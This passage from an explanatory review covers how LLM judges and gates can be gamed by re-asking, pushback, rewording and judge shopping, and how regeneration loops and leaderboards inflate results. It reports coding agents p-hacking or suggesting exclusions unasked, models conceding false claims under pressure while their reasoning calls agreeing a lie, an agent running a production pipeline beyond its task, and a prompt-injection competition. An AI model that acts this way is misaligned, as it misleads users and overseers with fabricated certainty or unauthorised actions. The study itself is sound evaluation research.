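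Those gains don't account for the extra calls. When Iyengar counted a judge call the same as generating another answer, always using nine calls scored 1.7 points below the best use of the same budget on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. Always using one call was nearly ideal on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA.

A team can find out which case it is in by running the vote on items it has already labelled and comparing the two factors. Feng and colleagues tested a similar approach, using trial measurements to choose between a single call and a vote. On 120 new items, the chosen method beat the other by 5.9 points on average across five settings.

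### Different judges instead of repeated calls

Asking one judge repeatedly does not remove its bias, so it may be better to ask a different judge the second time. Apollo Research compared the two options on 2,904 records of coding agents at work. A model had inserted faults into the records, such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions, and sixteen models scored how serious each fault was from 1 to 10. Averaging scores from different models consistently beat averaging repeated scores from one model. The largest models gained little from repetition because their scores were already stable.

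The choice of models matters because models from the same developer often make the same mistakes. Errors correlated as highly as 0.78 between two Claude models, and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The best panels of two or three models all combined models from different developers.

Panels did only slightly better than a good single judge. The best single model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, compared with 0.91 for the best pair and 0.92 for the best three. Even these gains may be overstated, since Apollo Research picked the best panels using the same data it scored them on. Panels may also agree with the reference scores partly because those scores combined several models' judgments too, although the process that produced them used information about which fault was in each record.

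A mixed panel helps when some of its members tend to score too high and others too low. In one record, an agent was asked only to fix a bug and write tests, but it ran a full production pipeline, which made changes to live data that were hard to reverse. All three judges scored this below the reference score of 8: Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 6 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. If a gate blocked anything scored 7 or higher, both the average of these scores and a majority vote would let the action through. It would be blocked only if one judge's score were enough to block it.

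Jain and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on the student feedback, where nearly all the judges were too lenient. A simple majority of the 14 models caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When any four models could veto an item, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback, but more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback still passed. The researchers used human labels to choose the threshold of four, so a team with other judges or another task would need its own labels.

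## Pushing back, rewording the question and changing the judge

An asker who resubmits the same item unchanged relies on the judge's randomness. The asker can improve the odds by arguing with the judge, rewording the request or finding a more lenient judge. An AI agent can also do this on the asker's behalf, and may try dozens of approaches before reporting a favourable answer.

### Asking again in the same conversation

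If the asker stays in the conversation, the judge's input includes its earlier answer, which makes a change less likely, and the asker's displeasure, which makes a change more likely.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated the effect of pushback from the effect of being asked again. They ran about 760,000 replayed conversations across eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what the user seems to want.) Each replay contains a question, an answer already given, and a follow-up message asking for a final answer. In the pressured version, the follow-up opens with a line of pushback, such as "I don't think your answer is right." The control is identical except that it omits that line. The effect of the pushback is the share of answers that change with the line minus the share that change without it. Most replays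 used one of 240 short moral stories and asked the model whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable.

Models sometimes change their answers when asked again in the same conversation without pushback, but less often than when asked in a new one. When a model had given an answer it rarely gave to that question, asking in a new conversation would have returned the usual answer 79% of the time. Asking again in the same conversation did so only about 33% of the time. Someone who gets a no from a model that usually says yes therefore has a better chance of getting a yes by starting a new conversation than by politely asking again in the old one.

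Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, compared polite re-asks with bare challenges. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. When the user asked it to answer again and change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong, it dropped 5 right answers and corrected none of the 81 wrong ones. When the user said "Again, briefly", it dropped 12 right answers and corrected 4 wrong ones. But when the user said "I think that's wrong" and offered no alternative, it dropped 71 right answers and corrected 12 wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%.

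A trivia question has many possible answers, so replying only "I think that's wrong" doesn't indicate which one the user wants. But a gate has only two possible answers, yes and no, so the same reply after a no is a request for a yes.

Frontier models seem much harder to sway this way. In the replays, "Are you sure?" and plain insults changed answers by only 2 to 3 percentage points on average, firmer challenges by 8 or 9, and stating the opposite opinion by 12 to 13. The effects differed greatly between models.

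### Which pushback works, and on which items

The table shows how far two kinds of pushback moved four of the models, in percentage points. The opinion line is a fairly confident statement of the opposite verdict, and the challenge is only "I don't think your answer is right."

| Model | Opposite opinion | Bare challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
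| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The models' ranking by how far opinions moved them was almost uncorrelated with their ranking under challenges (the average correlation was −0.01). The rankings were similar across different strengths of opinion, and also across different strengths of challenge. A team that picks the judge least affected by "I don't think your answer is right" could therefore pick one that is swayed by a stated opinion.

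Users who sounded more certain did not always move a model's answers more. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 35.6 points when the user was hesitant and 10.8 when the user was certain. Pushback had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra changed only 2 answers in 24,000 replays of its initial answers.

Pushback worked best where the model was already unsure. Huang and Zhang first had each model judge every story 21 times. Stating the opposite opinion had a 39.7-point larger effect on stories where at least four of the 21 answers went against the majority than on stories where all 21 agreed. The gap was 36.5 points for the bare challenge. On the ten stories that most divided Claude Sonnet 5, the opinion moved its answers by 91.7 points. An asker can also exploit this uncertainty by repeating the question unchanged, which is most likely to succeed on the same stories.

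Pushback also changed answers on items that a model had judged consistently. Claude Sonnet 5's answers shifted by 17.5 points on stories where all 21 of its answers had agreed. Such stories were common enough to account for about half the total effect in the three models most swayed by opinions. Resubmitting one of them unchanged would rarely get a different answer, but pushback sometimes did, so a test of repeatability alone would miss this weakness.

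When models had to answer yes or no, pushback tended to shift them towards "no", whatever "no" meant. Among 90 combinations of model and pushback line, 37 showed a clear shift towards "no" and 9 towards "yes". If gates behave the same way, a gate asked "Should this be blocked?" may be easier to push towards approval than one asked "Should this be approved?" The experiment didn't involve gates, but a team could easily test both wordings on its own gate.

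### Longer arguments

A determined asker can do much more than push back once. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who made a new argument at every turn, for up to 25 turns. The run ended the first time the other model asserted the user's false claim as its own view, so one concession was enough, just as it is when someone re-asks until they get a yes.

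On 100 questions that contained a false assumption, GPT-5.6 Terra gave in to pushback within 5 turns on 25% and within 25 turns on 65%. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 42% to 74%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 51% to 97%. (On 2% to 6% of the questions, these models had not stated the correct position in the first place.) The models held out better on a second set of questions, which contained stereotypes. GPT-5.6 Terra gave in on none of these within 5 turns and on 20% within 25. A short test of pushback can therefore make a judge look much firmer than it is.

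The models often gave in while their reasoning still contained the right answer. Among models whose reasoning the researchers could read, this happened in 50% to 89% of the analysed turns in which the model conceded. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, eventually agreed that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road, although it called agreeing a lie in its reasoning.

These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Yao and colleagues, in which persistence almost never won approval. The reviewers in that experiment had written criteria and verified facts to rely on, while the models in Tang and colleagues' experiment had only a minimal system prompt. Tang and colleagues' simulated user also tailored each argument to the model's last reply and could continue for much longer. Either difference might explain the conflicting results, but nobody has yet tested them separately.

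### When the new verdict is a correction

A judge should change its verdict when it hears a good objection, and one that never did would be useless for appeals. A changed verdict therefore doesn't always mean that the judge gave in to pressure.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found some support for this. It tested eight models on multiple-choice questions and countered each answer with another model's argument for a different choice. All eight gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4.1 dropped 49.0% of its wrong answers and 23.5% of its right ones. However, saying only "The answer should be C", with no reasons, persuaded the models 84.5% of the time on average, compared with 56.1% for a full argument, and made them abandon three-quarters of their right answers.

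When challenged, some models recheck their work and others change their answers without checking. Huang and Zhang could distinguish the two on arithmetic problems, which have known answers. Under most of the civil pushback lines, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 70% to 91% of replies, up from 15% without pushback, and those replies usually reached the right answer. A stated opinion made it give up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Under the same opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, and when it showed no calculations, it changed its answer 98% of the time. A flip rate (here the share of answers changed after a challenge) would count both models' changes in the same way.

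But even a judge that is more likely to reverse a wrong refusal than a right one can become a worse gate, because askers only challenge refusals. Suppose the gate used earlier, which approves 90% of good changes and 5% of bad ones, responds to challenges as GPT-4.1 did, reversing 49% of its wrong refusals and 23.5% of its right ones. If the asker challenges every refusal once, the approval rate rises from 90% to 94.9% for good changes and from 5% to 27.3% for bad ones. A good change is then about 3.5 times as likely to be approved as a bad one, down from 18 times.

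This is because most refusals were right. If half the submitted changes are good, about nine in ten refusals are of bad changes. The gate is twice as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a right one, but 82% of the refusals it reverses were right. The rates come from trivia-like questions and are only illustrative, but the imbalance will arise at any gate whose refusals are mostly correct.

Presenting the objection to the judge differently helps somewhat. Kim and Khashabi also showed each model its original answer and the counterargument side by side in a new session and asked which was more accurate. Seven of the eight models accepted the counterargument less often than when it came as a user's reply. GPT-4.1 abandoned only 13.4% of its right answers this way, but 39.7% of its wrong ones. At those rates, the gate in the example would pass 17.7% of bad changes instead of 27.3%. This is still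 far above the 5% it passes on the first query, because the judge reconsiders only its refusals.

### Rewording the question or changing the judge

An argument with a judge at least stays in one transcript. If the asker rewrites the prompt or switches to another model, each attempt is a separate conversation, and the one that succeeds contains no sign of the others.

*Large Language Model Hacking* measured how large this effect can be in research. Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether Conservative manifestos are more right-wing on economics than Labour ones. A language model labels the passages, and a statistical test compares the two parties. The test produces a *p-value*, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there is no real difference. By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as "statistically significant", so the test is a gate with a false-acceptance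 rate of 5%.

However, the 5% holds only if the labels are sound. A different model or prompt will label some passages differently, so the same test will give a different p-value. The paper calls any wrong conclusion that results from these choices "LLM hacking", whether it is accidental or deliberate. The deliberate kind is re-asking until yes, because the researcher keeps trying models and prompts until the labels support the conclusion they want.

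Researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Where no real effect existed, at least one of the combinations they tried produced a significant one 94.4% of the time. Where an effect did exist, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one produced a significant effect in the wrong direction in 68.3%.

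Honest researchers who make one reasonable choice of setup can also reach wrong conclusions. With the best models, a randomly chosen setup led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and with small models for about half. These figures include missed effects as well as invented ones, so they aren't directly comparable with the 94.4%. The choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk, so careful prompt-writing offers little protection. The best predictor of error was how close a result lay to the significance threshold. As with pushback, borderline cases were the most vulnerable, with error rates approaching 70% near p = 0.05.

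### Human reviewers disagree too

Shopping for a lenient judge also works with human judges, because qualified reviewers often disagree. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested this in 2014 by sending 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of them, about a quarter. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, the committees disagreed on about 23%. If authors could submit to both committees and keep the better decision, every disputed paper would get in.

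Disagreement among analysts can be just as useful to someone who wants a particular answer. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project in which 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A campaign group that commissioned several such teams could quote whichever one agreed with it, even though no team had done anything wrong.

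### Agents that search on the asker's behalf

*P-hacking* means trying different analyses of the same data until one gives a significant result, then reporting that analysis as if it were the only one tried. A p-hacker changes the analysis, for instance by dropping outliers or picking a subgroup, while LLM hacking changes the labels that go into it. A study that uses LLM labels can suffer from both.

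P-hacking used to take an analyst hours, but a coding agent, which writes and runs its own code, can do it in minutes. The asker may never see the analyses the agent tried and rejected.

Meta has seen this with an agent that helps its staff run A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different users. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) report in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* that some employees asked the agent whether the new version came out significantly ahead in any seven-day period. Others named a date whose removal would make the result significant and asked the agent to find a valid reason to remove it. Some of these requests worked, and in some sessions the agent suggested dropping unfavourable days without being asked. The report doesn't give a rate.

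A four-week test contains 22 different seven-day periods. Even if someone checked only the four separate weeks, and the results were independent, a change with no effect would look significant in at least one week 18.5% of the time.

Meta had designed the agent so that validated code, not the language model, calculated every reported figure. This prevents made-up numbers, but it can't prevent p-hacking, where each number is correct and the problem is which one the asker sees. The company now audits finished sessions for searches across metrics or dates, exclusions added after the fact, and tests extended after someone has seen the results.

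In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) measured how often agents do this. They simulated trials of a job-support programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome. The agent could choose among nine outcomes, such as earnings and hours worked, each measured at two dates, and could decide whom to include and what to control for. The prompt asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged the agent to explore. A test chosen in advance would be significant about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. GPT-6-Luna found a significant result every time when given data from a real workplace-wellness study with the treatment shuffled so that it could have no effect.

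A request for a compelling result was enough to make these agents cheat, even though nobody had asked them to and the prompt told them to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding.

The same model can behave quite differently on another task. The researchers also gave agents data from a well-known study of New Jersey's minimum wage and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined, explaining that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence", although it had taken those looks. Its choice of analysis did not measurably depend on the results. It sometimes recognised the dataset, but disguising the data made little difference. One refusal is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe to use on other tasks.

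### Correcting for the agent's search

Researchers can wipe an agent's memory and run it again, which they can't do with a human p-hacker. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how much an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result.

Suppose the agent has chosen an analysis and reported a p-value, p. The researchers draw many random subsets of the data and run the agent's finished code on each one. They sort the subsets into a favourable pile, where the code gives a p-value of p or lower, and an unfavourable pile. Then they give subsets from both piles to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, and count how often it chooses the same analysis again. If a₁ is that share in the favourable pile and a₀ is the share in the unfavourable pile, the corrected p-value is

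p × a₁ / [p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀]

If the agent picks the analysis equally often in both piles, the result didn't influence its choice and the p-value stays the same. If it picks the analysis only when the result looks good, a₀ is zero and the corrected p-value is 1, so the finding has no statistical support.

On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna reported a gain in employment with p = 0.025. Fresh copies chose the same analysis on 12.6% of favourable subsets and 7.2% of unfavourable ones, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.043. That is still below 0.05, but the researchers could no longer call the finding significant after allowing for the limited number of reruns.

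In the simulated trials, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, but the corrected test also missed some real effects. When the researchers added an effect that a test chosen in advance would detect 79% of the time, the corrected test detected it 49.5% of the time. For a larger effect, the figures were 99% and 88%.

The method needs hundreds of agent runs for each finding, and it fails if the agent rarely makes the same choice twice. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, the agent did not choose the original analysis in any rerun, so the method could not estimate a correction and treated the finding as not significant.

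Agents could instead correct for their own searching, which would take less computation, and some do so without being asked. But they count only the tests they happened to run, and the count varies widely. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the rerun method gave 0.053. On subsets of the same data, it counted from 6 to 194 tests. In the simulated trials, none of the four agents used a corrected p-value for the finding it put forward.

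The largest gap in the rerun method is its assumption that whoever wrote the prompt hadn't seen any results. If a manager dislikes the agent's answer, rewrites the prompt and runs it again, the correction accounts for the agent's search but not the manager's, because nobody can reset the manager to see what they would have done with other data.

### When the verdict changes but the numbers don't

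An agent can also say yes more often without finding much stronger evidence. Alizadeh and colleagues gave two coding agents the immigration question that the 73 teams had studied, and ran each agent 20 times under each prompt. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs. When a second prompt told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it found support in 18 of 20. Yet the share of its estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be chance.

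The change was in how Claude Code got from the estimates to a conclusion. Under the neutral prompt, half of its conclusions cited a decision rule it had written down beforehand, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the second prompt, only 2 of 20 did. Twelve of the 20 plans written under that prompt contained no rule, and at least ten of those twelve runs ended in a supportive verdict. The agent loosened a stated rule in only three runs. Codex, given the same instruction, went from 3 supportive verdicts to 5, so the effect depends heavily on the agent.

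Telling the agents what the asker believed had much less effect than telling them what to find. When the prompt gave the agent the identity of a researcher who believed the hypothesis, supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, changes small enough to be chance. Gunsilius and colleagues suggest that this resistance is recent. They gave agents pro- and anti-immigration identities. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported significant negative effects, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant positive ones. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned view. But GPT-6-Luna also produced false findings in 98% of the simulated trials, so resistance to one kind of prompt is little evidence of resistance to another.

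An auditor who compared only Claude Code's estimates under the two prompts would have seen almost no sign of the instruction. Correcting the p-values wouldn't have helped much, because they hadn't changed. The auditor would have needed to compare each conclusion with the rule in the agent's plan, but most of the affected runs had no such rule.

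## Keeping the best of many outputs or scores

When a judge rejects a model's code, the pipeline can have the model write a new version and submit that instead, repeating this until the judge accepts one. The judge sees each version only once, but if the model writes many bad versions, the judge may well accept one of them.

### How often a regeneration loop succeeds

Suppose a share p of the model's outputs for some task are correct. The chance that an output is correct and the judge accepts it is a = tp. The chance that the judge accepts an output, whether or not it is correct, is s = tp + f(1 − p). The loop returns the first output that the judge accepts and stops after N tries if the judge accepts none.

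To succeed on try number i, the loop needs i − 1 rejections followed by a correct output that the judge accepts. If the outputs are independent, the probability of this is (1 − s)^(i−1) × a. Adding these probabilities for all N tries gives a geometric series, and its sum is

(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and it doesn't depend on N. The second factor is the chance that the judge accepts something within N tries, and it approaches 1 as N grows. More tries therefore can't raise the success rate above a/s, which is called the *precision ceiling*.

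Iyengar proves that the formula also holds for a system that generates all N outputs first and then picks one at random from those the judge accepted. A random pick is the same as taking the first accepted output in a shuffled list. Stopping at the first yes is therefore as accurate as generating all N outputs and picking this way, and it saved 5% to 25% of the budget on a set of programming problems.

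The table applies the formula to a judge with t = 90% and f = 5%. The model gets the easier task right 20% of the time and the harder one 1% of the time.

| Tries allowed | Easier task: correct | Wrong | Nothing accepted | Harder task: correct | Wrong | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 4% | 78% | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 10 | 75% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 38% | 55% |
| 100 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 15% | 84% | 0.2% |

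The ceiling is 82% for the easier task and 15% for the harder one, with the same judge. On either task, a yes from this judge multiplies the odds that an output is correct by 18. The odds start at 1 to 4 on the easier task and rise to 18 to 4. On the harder task they start at 1 to 99 and rise only to 18 to 99, so most of the accepted outputs are wrong.

A team that watches only whether the loop finishes will miss this. Rautenberg and Schippkus arrive at the same ceiling from the other side, as the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, but what they call "pipeline failure" is a run in which the judge accepts nothing. On the harder task, that failure rate would be 0.2% after 100 tries, while 84% of runs handed over a wrong output. (They do analyse wrong selections separately, and use a majority vote on each output to reduce them.)

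Most pipelines handle a mix of easy and hard tasks without any way to identify which are which. If half the tasks are like the easier one and half like the harder one, 68% of the accepted outputs are correct with one try per task, 60% with up to ten tries and 49% with no limit. The easy tasks finish early, so later acceptances come increasingly from the hard ones. An output that the judge accepts on the first try has a 68% chance of being correct, compared with 43% for one that it accepts after nine rejections. The number of rejections is worth logging because they are evidence that the task is hard, even though they were of different outputs and so aren't direct evidence against the accepted one.

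### When to stop regenerating

The ceiling comes from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). At the time, many researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by retrying until its answer passed a check. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on short programming problems that come with two sets of tests. They accepted programs that passed the ordinary tests, then used a much more thorough set to find which of those programs were wrong.

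The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. If a strong model's accuracy on a single try is above a weak model's ceiling, the weak model can't catch up however many attempts it gets. This was true of several models compared with GPT-4o. Only a check with no false acceptances removes the ceiling. A proof checker meets this standard, so a system can safely generate proofs until one passes, provided the formal statement is the one it was supposed to prove.

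Retrying can also do harm well before it reaches the ceiling. Stroebl and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a correct program and nothing for giving up, and deducted 0 to 8 points for a wrong program that passed the tests. Even when they didn't count the computation used, the best number of tries was often below ten. With weak models and large penalties, it was sometimes zero.

The half-and-half mix of tasks above behaves the same way. If a wrong output does as much harm as a correct one does good, seven tries per task is best, because most of the tasks still open after that are hard ones where the next yes will probably be a mistake. If a wrong output does twice as much harm, the loop should stop after one try. If it does four times as much, the team shouldn't use the loop at all.

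With only one try, a gate can also cost more than it saves. In one of Iyengar's tests, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of software issues without a gate, but only 25.1% when a language model had to approve the fix first. The gate rejected some correct fixes, and the agent had no second attempt. (The comparison counts a wrong fix as no worse than no fix.)

The earlier finding that a fixed set of tests passed 1.5% of a weak model's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's comes from Iyengar's replication of part of the 2024 study. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the share of its wrong programs that passed was 0.97. This need not contradict Stroebl and colleagues, because Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass, while they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on how many wrong programs the model writes.

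Both can be true. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and the tests pass every correct program. If f is 1.5% for the weak model and 31% for the strong one, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong but only 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model makes so few mistakes. But on harder problems, where each model is right only 1% of the time, the same values of f would make 60% of the weak model's accepted programs wrong and 97% of the strong model's. These rates may not carry over to harder problems, but if they do, retrying is most dangerous when a strong model works at the edge of its ability.

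A judge that gives scores is easier to repair than a set of pass-or-fail tests, because its threshold can be moved. For 16 of 19 scoring models, wrong answers from a larger Llama model cleared a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from a smaller one. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give.

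### Building a loop around a target failure rate

A team can also choose an acceptable failure rate, then work out how strict the gate has to be to meet it. Watts and Sokol do this in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, using a method called Repeated Checking with Regeneration. Several copies of an LLM checker vote on each output, and the system generates new outputs until one gets enough approvals. Every vote counts and a rejection is final for that output, so nobody can get a bad output through by asking about it again.

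The method needs a few measurements from a trial: the share of outputs that are bad (b), how often one checker approves good and bad outputs, and what a check costs compared with generating an output. From the approval rates, the binomial distribution gives the chance that a good output collects enough votes (G) and the chance that a bad one does (B). The share of accepted outputs that are bad is then

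bB / [bB + (1 − b)G]

This is one minus the precision ceiling. A short program tries different combinations of checker count and approval threshold, then picks the cheapest one that meets the target.

Watts and Sokol tried the method on two tasks with older OpenAI models. In one, GPT-4o-mini answered a mathematics problem and then faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer. Its final answer was wrong 62% of the time. A single checker approved 73% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones, so about 32% of the answers accepted by a loop with one checker would have been wrong. With six checkers, 15.6% of 1,000 accepted answers were wrong, and the formula had predicted 15.5%. Each accepted answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one.

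In the other task, a customer-service bot had to keep a password secret. The bot leaked it in 22% of unchecked replies and in 3.2% of accepted ones, compared with a prediction of 2.2%. (The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but the predictions for both tasks match its formula only with a threshold of three.)

The prediction for the bot was too low because the formula assumes that all bad outputs are equally likely to get a vote. A second version, which gives each sampled output its own probability of being accepted, predicted 17.2% and 4.2%. Both were slightly too high, which is a safer error than being too low.

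The two versions differ much more at very low failure rates. For one failure in a trillion on the mathematics task, the estimated cost is 50 times that of an unchecked answer in the first version and 109 times in the second. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the measurements came from 100 outputs on one task and 50 on the other. If 1% of all outputs were bad in a particular way, a sample of 50 would include none of them about 60% of the time. If the checkers always approved those outputs, no number of votes would bring the failure rate much below 1%. Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate keeps falling only if some good output has a higher approval rate than every bad one, and they acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this.

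### Keeping the highest-scoring output

Best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of a fixed number n of outputs, also has a limit on its success rate. As n grows, the winner comes from the top of the judge's score range, so the success rate approaches the share of top-scoring outputs that are correct. That share can be higher or lower than the share of correct outputs among all those a yes-or-no gate would accept.

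Iyengar found that picking the highest-scoring output worked better than yes-or-no judging on one benchmark and worse on another. On MATH-500, the output with the highest combined score from a set of judging models was correct 86% to 93% of the time, depending on n, compared with about 81% for yes-or-no judges. On the harder GPQA questions, the highest-scoring output was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single yes-or-no call. A team can't tell in advance which result it will get, but testing on a few dozen labelled tasks would give it a good idea.

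### The luck in a winning score

Developers also test several prompts or model versions on one benchmark and report the best score. Suppose each of ten variants would correctly answer 70% of all possible questions of this kind. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error of one variant's score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the best score will be about 73%, 3 points too high. With two variants the excess is 1.2 points, and with a hundred it is 5.1.

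This assumes that each variant's luck is independent of the others'. In practice the variants answer the same questions, so a lucky set of questions raises all their scores together and the gaps between them are smaller. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.8, the 3 points become 1.4. A longer test also reduces the excess, but halving it takes four times as many questions.

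Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Choosing the top scorer is still sensible, because better variants tend to score higher, but it is a mistake to quote the winning score as the performance to expect. According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), the fraction of the winner's lead that is real equals, on average, the fraction of the spread in scores that comes from true differences between the variants. If half the spread is noise, half the lead will disappear on new questions.

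The self-improvement loops in that paper propose changes to an AI system, test them and keep the ones that seem to help. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by 2 points, and the test's standard error is also 2 points. The test will show a gain 16% of the time, and those gains will average about 1 point. If the loop tests ten such changes independently and accepts any that shows a gain, it has an 82% chance of adopting at least one. Each test is unbiased, but the loop records only the apparent gains as progress.

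### Leaderboards

The top score on a public leaderboard is the best of far more than ten. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks with results for 173 models, is luck. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked all the models on that sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. They did this 5,000 times, averaged the differences, and scaled the average down to allow for the smaller sample. Each sample used every model's actual results on the same tasks, so the method doesn't have to assume that the models' luck is independent.

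The two models tied for first place had scored 79.2%, an estimated 0.9 points too high. This error is smaller than in the example with ten variants, probably because the models' results are correlated and most of the 173 are not close to the top. But it is large compared with the gaps people care about. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Thirteen models were too close to the lead for the test to separate them reliably.

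This can happen even if no developer does anything wrong and the questions are kept secret. Developers who can choose which results to publish can make the effect larger. *Chatbot Arena* is a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), some companies could test several variants privately and publish only the one that did best. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, enough to predict that a model would win about 57% of votes against an opponent that was actually its equal. A weaker family of models could overtake a stronger one that had entered only once.

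Part of such a gain may be real, since the best of 20 variants may truly be better than the average one. But a reader who sees only the published score can't separate skill from luck without knowing how many variants the company tried. The leaderboard's operator knows that number and could publish it.

### Choosing on one set of questions and reporting on another

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner using some questions and report its score on others. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of this called SIREN for automated prompt search, in which a program tries many prompts and keeps the best. SIREN freezes the shortlist of prompts, then splits a fresh set of questions in half at random. It uses one half to decide how much weight each prompt gets and the other to score the weighted mix. It repeats this ten times and averages the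 results.

Zhang and colleagues compared SIREN with reporting the winner's own score, using eleven open-weight models, two search programs, and questions in mathematics and law. On average, the winner's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points too high, depending on the search program and subject. SIREN's average error was never more than 0.2 points. Using the winner's score to decide whether the tuned prompts beat the default gave the right answer in 109 of 176 cases, while using SIREN gave it in 167.

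However, these figures overstate the error in the winner's score. The study measured every method against a target based on SIREN's weighting, which gives a prompt that scores 10 points higher only about 11% more weight. The target is therefore close to the average of the whole shortlist, and the best prompt is somewhat better than that average. A fairer comparison is with a method that picks a single winner on one half of the questions and scores it on the other. Over ten splits, that method averaged 1.0 points above the target, while the winner's own score averaged 1.9 points above it. So roughly half of the apparent error was luck, and the rest was a real advantage.

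### One success or every success

Best-of-n can also hide how unreliable a system is. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, independently on each try, it is almost certain to be right at least once in five tries but has only a 59% chance of being right all five times. The chance of at least one correct answer matters to someone who can recognise the right answer, but someone who will act on whichever answer comes next should care about the chance that every answer is correct.

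*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of how reliably language models answer easy questions, shows a similar gap in its human baseline, though the answers come from different people rather than repeated tries. Four people answered each of 315 candidate questions, and 80.3% of their answers were right, but all four were right on only 50.5% of the questions. Counting a question as solved if at least one of the four got it right would give a figure above 80.3%.

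The way the researchers chose the final questions adds a small winner's curse. They removed every question that fewer than three of the four people had solved, along with some others. The same people's answers to the remaining 136 questions were right 90.8% of the time. Much of the rise is real, because the hard questions were gone. But some questions will have stayed in because the four people who tried them got lucky, so a new group would probably score a little lower.

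### Red teaming

Red-teamers have good reason to keep the worst output, because one successful attack proves that a flaw exists, however many others fail. *Your AI agent can be compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models with *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Every model failed at least once, which shows that they all have the weakness. A user who wants to know how likely it is to cause harm also needs to know how often attacks succeed.

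Evaluators can report either a per-try rate, the share of all tries that succeed, or a per-scenario rate, the share of test scenarios in which at least one try succeeds. The per-scenario rate rises with the number of tries because it is an any-yes rule.

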